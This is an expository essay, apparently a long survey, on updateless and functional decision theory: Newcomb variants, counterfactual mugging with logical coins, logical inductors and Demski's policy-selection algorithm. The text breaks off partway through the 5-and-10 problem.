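Perhaps everyone should bind themselves in advance to take one box, in case they ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts a million dollars in the closed box only if she thinks you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game, and the open box holds $1,000 in each game. If the predictions are accurate, the payoffs are:

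| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If p is the probability of facing the original game and r the probability of facing the Revenge, the one-boxing disposition is better only if 999,000p is greater than 1,000,000r, which means the original has to be slightly more likely. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that the original is much more likely, because people constantly judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz has doubts about the everyday examples, because real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, which changes the payoffs.

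The same problem arises for counterfactual mugging. Another Omega could give $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first one. UDT can still calculate what to do by weighing both games by their prior probabilities. But whether the agent would have committed to paying then depends on how likely it thought each game was before it met either Omega. It can't use the first Omega's appearance to settle the question, because that would be updating.

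Also, a plan worth choosing may not always be worth carrying out. In Schwarz's Middle Knowledge case, going through the left door gets you $7. Behind the right door are a black box and a white box, and you may take one. A psychologist has put $10 in whichever box she thinks you would take if you went in, but you have no idea which that is. A causal agent that compares complete plans values "right, then black" and "right, then white" at $5 each, so it plans to go left. But if it considers only which door to take, it prefers the right one, because it expects that it would then pick the box with the $10. Its best plan therefore begins with an act it considers inferior. This is a problem for choosing plans by causal reasoning. UDT avoids it by treating the psychologist's prediction as dependent on the policy, but the case still shows that evaluating whole plans is not automatically an improvement.

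### Resolving to pay and then refusing

A critic of UDT can accept nearly everything said so far about the value of commitment and still refuse to pay. On this view, it is rational to resolve to pay, or to become the kind of agent that pays, but not to actually pay, because once the agent has seen tails, the $10,000 was available only in a case that did not happen.

MacAskill's version of this position starts by distinguishing a standard for judging success from a procedure for achieving it. Checkmate determines who wins at chess, but players choose most of their moves by rules of thumb. Similarly, we can use causal decision theory to judge acts, characters and rules separately. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even if it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. On this view, a disposition to pay Omega can be worth having even though each payment is a mistake.

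In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue that a rational person's intentions and acts have to fit together over time. They compare this to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through to be effective. Just as you can't plan to stop the club at the ball, on their view you can't rationally intend to take one box while planning to take both.

This continues an older tradition in philosophy. Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", in which an agent carries out a plan because it adopted the plan, even when another option now looks better. David Gauthier defended a similar view. Their views explain why an agent should keep a resolution it has made, but the agent in counterfactual mugging never had a chance to make one. Meacham says his cohesive theory differs from theirs on this point, since it does not require the agent to have made any plan.

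Meacham therefore has to explain why initial credences should govern a choice made later. He replies that a critic who assumes it is reasonable to maximise expected utility by one's current credences is begging the question. He says that giving intuitively correct answers is what would justify the cohesive theory. But the argument for it then depends on particular cases, and in some of them the theory's answers seem wrong.

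### Blackmail for a dollar

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, FDT, with a blackmail case. He imagines that you have a secret that would ruin you, and a blackmailer will keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and you will never be in a similar situation again. FDT advises you to refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because you are already being blackmailed, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

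A commenter objected that FDT does pay if the blackmailer is unreliable enough. Suppose exposure would cost you $100,000 and the blackmailer always approaches people who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if he approaches fewer than one in 100,000 of those who would refuse. Schwarz agreed that the details matter but pointed out that his example still works if the blackmailer is reliable enough. He also admitted that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

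He thinks you can get the benefits of refusing another way, by having different values. If you are proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, causal decision theory also tells you to refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave you alone.

### Bomb

In MacAskill's Bomb case, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else or any later prediction.

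FDT recommends taking Left because, if your decision procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would have been no bomb and no $100 to pay. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It requires an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring to choose the one that brings the most. He considers FDT's recommendation here worse than any that causal or evidential theory makes.

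Under the prior, an agent disposed to take Right almost always pays $100, while one disposed to take Left burns to death with probability 10⁻²⁴. Left is therefore the better policy as long as burning to death is less bad than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Someone who thinks it is worse than that should take Right, even under UDT.

Replying to MacAskill, Demski says that UDT is optimal in that it gets the highest expected utility according to the decision problem's prior. He argues that a problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, and the description of Bomb includes the odds. He compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor and then complains that the bet was irrational.

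MacAskill objected that judging by the prior would make you eat an avocado sandwich even after finding that you prefer hummus. Demski rightly replies that "eat whichever you turn out to like" is also a policy. His gambling comparison is less convincing, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the person facing the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it. Even if a bet was worth making, that does not by itself show that you should pay up when nobody can enforce it.

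### Could the situation exist only in a prediction?

UDT's recommendation depends on what the simulated agent sees, as a commenter on MacAskill's post noticed. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, how the agent would respond to a bomb doesn't affect the prediction. A UDT agent would then take Left when it was empty and Right when it contained a bomb, as MacAskill recommends. UDT and MacAskill disagree only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

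But then an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether it is the simulation. The commenter considered a selfish person in this position. If they are the simulation, they will vanish whichever box they choose, and if they are real, Left will kill them, so they should take Right. UDT can't reproduce this reasoning, because its utility function ranks complete histories of the world and can't mark one person in a history as "me". Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes. The first commenter answered that no binding commitment had been made, and didn't know how to argue against someone who took Right for that reason. The first commenter thought the difficulty mattered for humans but not for AI systems, because nobody has to build those with selfish values.

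Some defenders of FDT reply, more radically, that when a problem begins "you see a bomb", we shouldn't assume that anybody really sees one. An algorithm has a definite output even for inputs it will never receive, and a predictor can work out that output. The description may therefore apply only to the agent as the predictor imagines it, and whether it also applies to a real agent depends on what the agent would do. One LessWrong reply to Schwarz similarly argues that the person receiving a blackmail threat might be real or hypothetical, and that their decision determines which.

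Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He seems right about the cases as he and MacAskill intended them. Their predictors make mistakes, so sometimes a real person who would take Left does face a bomb. The reply Schwarz was answering explains how a response to an imaginary bomb can be useful, but it tells a person facing a real one only that their bad luck was extremely improbable.

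### Four motives for acting as UDT advises

An agent might pay Omega for any of at least four reasons, and they lead to different behaviour in other cases.

- It may have made a general commitment. An agent that starts with another decision theory can see that it will do better if it always acts as it would have wanted to bind itself. The commitment reflects the theory and beliefs it had at the time. A causal agent's commitment, for example, won't cover predictions based on scans made before it committed. An agent that already knows it has lost a coin toss has no reason to include that toss.
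- It may care about what happens in the other case. If it gives the heads case a weight of k relative to its own, it pays $100 for a prize of x whenever kx is greater than 100. In Nesov's game, any weight over 1% is enough. With a prize of only $101, a fully updateless agent would still pay, but an agent that cared half as much about the other case would refuse.
- It may suspect that it is inside Omega's simulation. This agent updates on what it sees and merely remains unsure where it is. The reasoning requires Omega to predict by running something that has the agent's experiences, and to tell the simulation that the coin landed tails when it may not have. That is hard to reconcile with Omega's perfect honesty.
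- It may have rejected the alternatives. Someone might dislike causal theory's answer to Newcomb's problem, find fault with evidential theory elsewhere, and distrust any theory that needs rules for estimating which of several copies one is. UDT is what remains. But an agent that adopts it for this reason still has to decide which prior to use.

An agent that is certain it is real and has made no commitment has only two possible reasons to follow the policy. It might care about what happens in the other case, or it might accept UDT as a whole. Neither reason is likely to persuade an agent that starts out caring only about the money it can still win.

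### A theory of commitment?

A July 2026 proposal would end part of the dispute by treating UDT and FDT as theories of commitment rather than of rational choice. You would commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and researchers working on these theories would work out what that covers. Taking the box with the bomb could still be irrational according to ordinary decision theory, but you would take it out of loyalty to your earlier self.

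This makes the advice easier to understand, and it fits what Schwarz says about bound agents carrying out plans. It also changes the original argument's conclusion, because it gives a reason to pay only to someone who has made the commitment. The commitment is good by definition, as the proposal presents it, only if "good to have committed to" already takes account of every game the agent might face, including Newcomb's Revenge. A person looking at a live bomb may also find the commitment impossible to keep.

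### Wei Dai's list

Dai himself has become less confident. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that he isn't sure UDT is even on the right track, and that it might have interested more philosophers as a source of new problems than as an advance. He lists seven, and knew of no definitive solution to any of them:

- Values that refer to "me", such as the selfish values in Bomb, are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with them would want to change how it decides. UDT excludes them, but humans seem to have them.
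- Agents may race to commit themselves before others do. The race extends to the order in which they work things out, and it isn't clear how to be updateless about logic.
- UDT treats rival ways of reasoning about one's own existence and location as different preferences. Dai asks whether this is right and, if so, where the preferences come from.
- Suppose a population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few causal agents that nobody can identify, and random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma. The causal agents do better, because they defect against partners who cooperate in the expectation of meeting their own kind.
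- Game theory in general is more confusing for UDT agents than for causal ones.
- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. Humans can't, so they need some other way to judge how their decisions correlate with those of others.
- Nobody has settled how to define what would follow if an algorithm returned a particular output, or shown that the available definitions lead to reasonable decisions.

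## Why does thinking longer count as updating?

UDT tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything. The agents in the examples so far learned by observing something, such as how a coin fell, but agents also learn by thinking. They can multiply two large numbers, search for a proof or run a program, and the result may change which policy looks best. An agent that then chooses by its new beliefs has updated, even though it has observed nothing.

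### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

A logical coin is a mathematical fact that an agent hasn't worked out and so treats as a matter of chance. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a 2009 follow-up to Nesov's post, replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. An even digit counts as tails and an odd digit as heads, and the payoffs stay the same. Omega announces that it has just found the digit to be 8, so it asks the agent for $100. Omega would have run the game whether the digit was even or odd.

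If p is the probability that the digit is odd, the policy of paying when asked is worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only if p is greater than 1/101. An agent that has not computed the digit can reasonably set p at one half, so it favours paying, as it would before a coin toss. An agent that has computed that the digit is even sets p at zero and refuses to pay, just like an agent that saw a real coin land tails, even though it could have done the calculation before Omega arrived, without observing anything new.

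Even an agent that follows UDT can make this mistake. It disregards Omega's announcement when it compares policies, because the announcement is an observation. But if it has already computed the digit, the probabilities it uses as its prior assign zero probability to the digit being odd.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, another LessWrong post, shows how this makes an agent dynamically inconsistent. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will play Omega's game, and the AI keeps the proceeds. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI must decide whether the program should pay if asked, which amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI takes the bet, so it writes a program that pays despite having proved that the digit is even. An agent that expects to think more later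 has the same reason to commit its later self in advance.

The digit's parity may be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4, and it seems odd to pay for the sake of a case it can see is impossible. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* illustrates this by comparing the trillionth digit of pi with the third. If Omega points out that the third digit is a 4 and asks for money, most of us would keep it. But someone who knows only six digits might want to commit now to paying on more distant ones, including any they later memorise. If so, the decision should depend on whether they knew the digit at some earlier time, rather than on how easily they can recall it when Omega asks, and it isn't obvious which earlier time to choose.

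A commenter on that post thinks we should ask whether Omega knew the digit before it made the offer, not how hard the digit is to calculate. If Omega plays only when it already knows that it will collect, paying never earns anything. This may explain our reaction to the third digit, which Omega almost certainly knew. But it doesn't apply to the original problem, where Omega's decision to play does not depend on the digit.

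### What is Omega predicting?

Unlike the result of a coin flip, a digit of pi could not have been different. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. Omega can't do this by running the agent's program, because the program will compute the digit and find that it is odd.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* proposes that Omega find the step in the program that computes the parity, replace the result with "even" and run the rest. One commenter objected that this has no objective answer in general, since the result depends on how Omega makes the replacement, and asked how Omega would handle a case in which 1 was even. Omega could instead tell a simulated agent that the digit is even. That prediction is well defined, but an agent that checks the digit will discover that Omega's statement is false.

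Philosophers call a supposition of this kind a counterpossible, because it supposes something logically impossible. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so no conclusion drawn from a counterpossible is better than any other. Yet some conclusions seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P = NP were true, and this would still make sense after someone had proved it false. But they knew of no formal method for evaluating such claims suitable for decision theory.

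Someone who refuses to pay could therefore object that the problem is ill-posed. The objection is fair for some versions of the problem, but weaker for the one in which an AI writes a program. A program that pays whenever Omega asks, whatever it has computed, will pay no matter which results Omega replaces. The ambiguity affects only agents whose decision to pay depends on the digit.

### Logical uncertainty

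*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Even if we know what program it runs, we might be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input might depend on a coin toss we didn't see, in which case no amount of thinking will help. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and we haven't done the calculation. The second kind is called logical uncertainty, and we can reduce it just by thinking.

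Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", because any statement implies a mathematical truth. Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

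Logical coins are awkward for UDT because a prior that obeys the laws of probability assigns certainty to the value of every digit of pi before the agent has thought about anything. An agent with such a prior would never pay on a logical coin. To pay, an agent has to judge the policy by the beliefs of a reasoner that hasn't finished thinking, and we need an account of what those beliefs should be.

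### How a logical inductor works

The best-developed account is the logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. It works like a market:

1. A theorem prover supplies a growing list of proven statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
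2. The inductor sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement φ. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so we can read the price on day n, written P_n(φ), as a probability.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day for responding to the prices. It is efficient if the time it needs to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n.
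4. To value a trader's holdings, we consider every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with what the theorem prover has listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit.
5. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

*Logical Induction* gives a simple example of exploitation. Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover lists the statement on day t, the trader has risked at most 50 cents a day before then and gains 50 cents a day from then on. Its profits grow without limit while its losses stay bounded, so this market is not a logical inductor.

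Trading strategies must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in prices can't cause a sudden jump in how much a trader buys or sells. Consider a statement that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise would trade at every price. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must have a price in between at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to build an inductor that combines the trades of more and more traders into one "supertrader" and each day sets prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain. This proves that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover.

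### What holds in the long run, and what doesn't hold early on

The rule against exploitation implies that the price of every statement eventually settles. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high. The rule also implies that the prices obey the laws of probability in the limit, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0.

Inductors can also learn patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, there may be no general proof that it does. For each input n, we can still quickly write down the statement that the output will be one of those three numbers, even if checking it would take centuries. When no general proof exists, the inductor's price for the nth statement on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. The inductor learns to use frequencies where it can find no pattern. If distant digits of pi are hard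 to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the nth digit being a 7.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the inductor to have only two of them, computability and being hard to exploit, and the other ten follow from these. One of those ten is self-trust, which means that a good reasoner should expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

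The theorems guarantee that the inductor's prices eventually become accurate, but they give no useful limit on how long this takes, so we learn little about its beliefs after a short run. In principle, a market could set absurd prices for the first million days and still qualify as a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an inductor that they describe as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". On any given day, it has prices for only finitely many statements and gives all the others a probability of zero. Early on, it may give zero both to "the trillionth digit of pi is even" and to "the trillionth digit of pi is odd".

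*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* suggests a way to fill in the missing prices. In a standard inductor, a trader's bet on one statement can depend on the price of any other, so finding one price requires working out all of them together. In the modified version, a bet can depend only on prices from the same day or earlier, and only on those of statements no longer than the one being bet on. A finite calculation can then recover what the inductor would have believed on an early day about any statement, however long, though that belief may not be a good one.

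### The simplest agent

The obvious way to build an agent on a logical inductor is to run the inductor for as long as possible and then act on its beliefs. Suppose there is time for n days. For each action a, the agent calculates

EU_n(a) = Σ_u u × P_n(U = u | A = a)

and takes the action with the highest value. Here A is the agent's action, U is the utility it receives and u runs over the possible amounts. Demski contrasts his own proposal with an agent of this kind in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, where a briefly run inductor chooses the policy instead.

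The simple agent is sensible for most purposes, because later beliefs are generally better and the inductor itself predicts that they will be. If someone offers the agent $10 for correctly guessing whether a digit of pi is odd or even, it wins $5 on average by guessing blindly and $10 by computing the digit first.

But it does badly in the logical version of counterfactual mugging. If n is large enough for the theorem prover to have found the digit, P_n gives almost no weight to the odd case, so the agent refuses to pay. Choosing a whole policy wouldn't help if the agent still used P_n to compare policies. With a smaller n, it might have given the two cases equal weight and paid. The agent is updateful about mathematics, and the more time it has to think, the worse it does in this game.

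Refusing to pay saves the agent $100 in a single game, but always refusing earns less than always paying over many games. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski considers a series of games that use consecutive digits of pi. About half the digits are odd, so always paying earns about $4,950 per game. The simple agent earns nothing, because it refuses when the digit is even and Omega, foreseeing this, gives it nothing when the digit is odd.

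Demski proposed an agent that takes advantage of this. It compares a finite set of strategies by how well each would have done on average over the series so far, and switches only when another strategy beats its current one by more than a set margin. This agent pays Omega. But we have to decide which series a game belongs to. In a series that contains only even digits, the strategy of paying always loses, so the agent refuses, even though each game is identical to one in the original series. Demski noted that the choice of series plays much the same role as the prior in UDT. As a rule of thumb, he suggested picking the broader series when nothing counts against it, but he had no general method for choosing.

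### Why the agent can't just go back to its prior

For an ordinary coin, "use the prior" is a clear instruction, because we can assign heads a probability of one half without tossing the coin.

If an agent gave every mathematical statement a probability of one half, each of the ten possible values of a digit would have a 50% chance, for a total of 500%, and the agent would accept terrible bets. To do better, it needs to know how the statements relate to one another. Finding that out takes calculation, and an updateless agent is supposed to set aside the results of calculation.

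People have tried to write a logical prior anyway. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to score whole theories, some of them inconsistent, by the probability that they satisfy a randomly chosen consistency condition. A statement gets the score of the highest-scoring theory that contains it. This method ran into trouble when Omega had to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an approach that made an agent updateless about which mathematical theory it was in, but this turned out not to be the same as being updateless about computations.

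A logical inductor supplies early beliefs, but its later beliefs don't come from conditioning the early ones on new information. A Bayesian agent's do, so its prior already contains its response to everything it might observe, and a policy chosen using the prior can take all those responses into account. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the way a logical inductor revises its beliefs is not very transparent. Its beliefs on day 10 may therefore give no useful indication of what it will believe on day 1,000, or of what it should do with those beliefs. *Embedded Agency* lists this mismatch between UDT and logical uncertainty as an open problem, and Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* counts the lack of updatelessness about computations as one of the two.

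Some people conclude that an agent should be updateless only about what it observes. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that UDT starts from a fixed collection of possible worlds, and that an agent learns from an observation only where it is in that collection. A calculation can show what the worlds themselves are like, which changes the value of every strategy. The commenter therefore leans towards refusing to pay when the coin is logical.

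This view depends on separating two kinds of uncertainty that are hard to keep apart. Another commenter imagines a fact about the world written on paper and locked in a safe whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the solution. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski says that being updateless about observations still seems worthwhile, but being updateless about logic doesn't seem to make sense. He is uncomfortable treating them so differently, though, and suspects that there is no clean division between them.

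### Plannable and unplanned observations

The UDT1.01 series of posts instead distinguishes observations that an agent can plan for from observations that it can't. An observation here is any data that affects what the agent does, including the results of its own calculations. It is plannable if the agent could decide beforehand how to respond to it, as if filling in a table with an action for each thing it might see. "Omega says the digit is even" is plannable, and the entry beside it might be "pay". An unplanned observation affects the agent's behaviour without having an entry in the table.

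An agent can't fill in the table without making unplanned observations. To estimate how well different tables would do, it has to calculate such things as how likely the digit is to be even, or how its response in one case would affect its payoff in another. If the results had been different, it would have written a different table, so they influence its actions even though the table includes no responses to them.

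Adding the results of the agent's own calculations to the table makes the problem larger. An agent that expects ten yes-or-no observations has to plan for 1,024 possible sequences. If it also plans for ten yes-or-no calculation results, it has to plan for 1,048,576. To choose among the larger tables, it needs further estimates, such as how its response to one result would affect its payoff if it had got another. The table doesn't cover those estimates either, and however far the agent extends it, the agent will have learned something in the process that it hasn't planned for.

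An agent that wants a good policy can't avoid all updating about mathematics, because it has to think before it chooses, and the quality of the policy depends on the beliefs it has by then. According to Demski, early beliefs would ideally already account for every update the agent might later make, so that a policy chosen using them would respond well to whatever the agent went on to compute. When he wrote, nobody had found beliefs like that. At least, he says, early beliefs should reflect how poor they are, so that the agent doesn't settle on a policy too soon.

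## How does policy selection with a logical inductor work, and what does it solve?

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017) proposes a method that doesn't require beliefs formed before any calculation. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the late beliefs. The early beliefs already reflect some mathematics, so the agent isn't fully updateless. But it will still pay Omega in a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi, if it chooses its policy before it has worked out the digit.

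### The algorithm

The agent faces a series of decision problems numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. On problem n, it has time to run the inductor for n days. The stopping function f fixes how many of those days come before the choice of policy, and f(n) must be much smaller than n. Demski's example is f(n) = log n. Writing m for f(n), the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for m days to get its early beliefs, P_m.
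2. It takes a finite set of policies, S_n. Each policy is a program that reads the late beliefs, P_n, and returns an action.
3. It scores each policy p in the set by E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p). This is the utility it expects, according to P_m, if it adopts p on a problem x whose early run lasts m days.
4. It adopts the policy with the highest score, except that on rare occasions it explores by adopting a policy from the set at random.
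5. It runs the inductor on to day n, gives P_n to the policy it has adopted, and takes the action that the policy returns.

One policy in the set might be "take the action with the highest expected utility according to P_n", which is how the simple agent of the last section behaves. Another might be "do the same, but pay Omega whenever it asks". An agent following the second policy pays Omega but still computes a digit before betting on it. An agent that stopped at day m and acted directly on P_m would also pay Omega, but it would have to bet on the digit without computing it.

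The score refers to x rather than n because n may be too long for the early market. With f(n) = log n, n has roughly as many digits as the early run has days, so the market may not yet trade any sentence that mentions it. The agent therefore chooses a policy for whichever problem has an early run of m days. It loses little by this, because the policy can consult sentences about the true n once it has the late beliefs. Demski also assumes that no exponential-time trader can exploit the inductor, whereas the usual condition covers only polynomial-time traders. This ensures that P_m eventually has good beliefs about sentences whose length is a fixed multiple of the length of m.

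### Why the set of policies must grow slowly

The set has to grow, or it might never include the best policy. But the early market has only poor estimates for new programs. Suppose the best established policy is worth $10 and the market values it correctly. Then a thousand new programs join the set, each worth $5, but the market's estimates for them vary widely and a few are above $10. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, so it adopts one of the overvalued programs. If the set keeps growing at this pace, the agent may keep making this mistake forever, even though the market eventually values each program correctly.

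Demski's solution relies on the rule that no efficient trader can exploit the inductor. Suppose the policies the agent adopts are systematically worth δ less than their scores. A trader may be unable to predict which policy will score highest, but it can find all those that score within some smaller amount ε of the highest and bet that they are all overvalued. Its profits would grow without limit, so in a logical inductor the overvaluation can't last. But the trader must have time to go through the set, which limits how fast the set can grow. Demski didn't calculate the limit, but he thought it quite likely that some rate of growth would work.

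### Why exploration must be unpredictable

Because the score is a conditional expectation, the agent can't score a policy it is certain not to adopt. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this difficulty in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An evidential agent that is sure it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can't evaluate taking only one, so it takes both, which confirms its belief.

Giving every option a small probability does not guarantee sensible scores. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent expects turning right to go badly, because it would then be malfunctioning in other ways too. If that is its only reason for turning left, it has made a mistake that it will never discover. An agent that sometimes explores would discover the mistake, because it sees what happens when it turns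 right with its circuits intact.

If the early market can predict when the agent will explore, it can treat those rounds as a special case and keep its bad estimates for all the others. Demski therefore makes exploration depend on the early market's own prices. For example, the agent might explore whenever a certain statement is true, where the statement is true if and only if its own price on day m is below one cent. Traders could profit by buying such statements if they were always priced well below one cent, since they would all be true, and by selling them if they were always priced well above, since they would all be false. So the price has to stay near one cent, and the market can't predict in which rounds the agent will explore.

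Other agents may still be able to predict the exploration, which is useful. *Embedded Agency* describes someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Stealing might benefit the applicant if it were a random experiment that the interviewer couldn't have foreseen. But if the applicant made a regular practice of stealing, the interviewer would foresee it and not hire them. An agent that learns only from unpredictable experiments could therefore wrongly conclude that stealing is worthwhile.

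*Predictable Exploration*, a forerunner of Demski's algorithm, proposes exploring from the viewpoint of an earlier market state for this reason. P_m can't predict when the agent will explore, but anyone who runs an inductor for longer can work out which policy the agent has adopted and respond to it. The agent then learns what happens when others know its policy. It needs to explore whole policies rather than single actions, because predictable experiments with single actions would show it what happens when others know exactly what it will do, which doesn't help in games where its actions should be unpredictable.

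### UDT 2 and the choice of a successor

Wei Dai described a similar idea on a private mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted it in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. UDT 1.1 ignores how long the agent spends choosing its policy, which can matter. In one of Dai's examples, Omega simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and fills the closed box only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The real agent has 10^200 steps in which to decide. If it uses them all, the simulation won't have chosen in time, so the closed box will be empty even if the agent finally takes only that box.

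A UDT 2 agent chooses which program to become and when to become it. Its mathematical intuition works continuously to improve its estimates, and the agent interrupts it at intervals. At each interruption, the agent considers every program it could become at that moment and becomes the one with the highest expected utility. One of these programs lets the intuition run for another period and then chooses again.

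Dai's main motivation was a prisoner's dilemma in which agent A must decide quickly and agent B has far more time. If both follow UDT 1.1, B will probably simulate A, learn what it does, and defect. With UDT 2, A could turn itself into a program K that cooperates only if both agents become K within some time limit. If B then simulates A, it finds that becoming K is its best choice. Dai thought UDT 2 would also solve his problem of the numbered copies that must choose differently. Both copies would become the program "A if the input is 1, otherwise B", provided each took its own choice of program as evidence of the other's. But he never worked out a precise formulation, and when he reposted the idea he wrote that he was "not very happy with it".

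When a commenter asked how policy selection differed from UDT 2, Demski said that policy selection has a precise definition and is only mostly updateless, with f determining how much. He didn't think it solved any problem that UDT 2 would be expected to get wrong. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he adds that a UDT 2 agent decides as it goes how long to think before choosing, whereas policy selection allows a fixed, short time. One of the available policies is to wait and choose later, which makes this difference less important.

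If the early market can pick any program, policy selection could amount to letting a crude agent design its successor, with no assurance that the successor will work well. The successor might ignore P_n and compute different beliefs. Demski accepts that the formula permits this, but in the problems he considered, the policies that did well were simple programs that relied on P_n for most of their reasoning. The simple agent's rule only has to compare a few expected values. He would have liked the good policies to have some recognisable structure, so that the agent wasn't choosing among programs blindly.

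### How it differs from averaging over past games

In Demski's earlier proposal, *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, the agent also pays Omega, but it does so by following whichever strategy has the best average payoff over a series of games. He proved that the agent's own average is eventually at least as high as that of any strategy it considers, minus a small margin. The proof assumes that each strategy's average converges and that the agent can eventually make up for early mistakes. The guarantee doesn't hold if a single early decision has permanent effects, and the agent ignores such effects when it chooses.

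The averaging agent needs a theory of what it would have earned had it followed each strategy, and Demski assumed that one was available. Policy selection instead uses conditional probabilities, which exploration keeps reasonable. It also relies on the early market's uncertainty about the digit rather than on an average over many digits. Demski considers this an improvement because the agent no longer has to place its problem in an arbitrary series.

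The series still has some influence, because the inductor learns from earlier problems and the score covers every problem x with f(x) = m. If Omega played only on even digits of pi and always asked for money, the early market could learn this pattern without computing any particular digit, and the agent would refuse to pay.

Demski's results describe what the agent does in the limit, as n grows, and a slow-growing f delays its progress toward that limit. With f(n) = log₂ n, the early run reaches 30 days only when the full run lasts about a billion days. Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick" because it depends on a good choice of f and gives no guidance on choosing it. He thought it deserved attention because it solved more problems at once than any other trick he knew. The requirements on f vary from problem to problem.

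### The 5-and-10 problem

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It wrongly takes the $5 because it can reason about its own program. The agent searches for proofs that taking $5 leads to a payoff of x and taking $10 leads to a payoff of y. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

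We might expect the search to fail, since the agent really would get $10 by taking the $10. But consider the statement P: "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0." The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic a false statement implies anything.
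3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own proof system can establish this.
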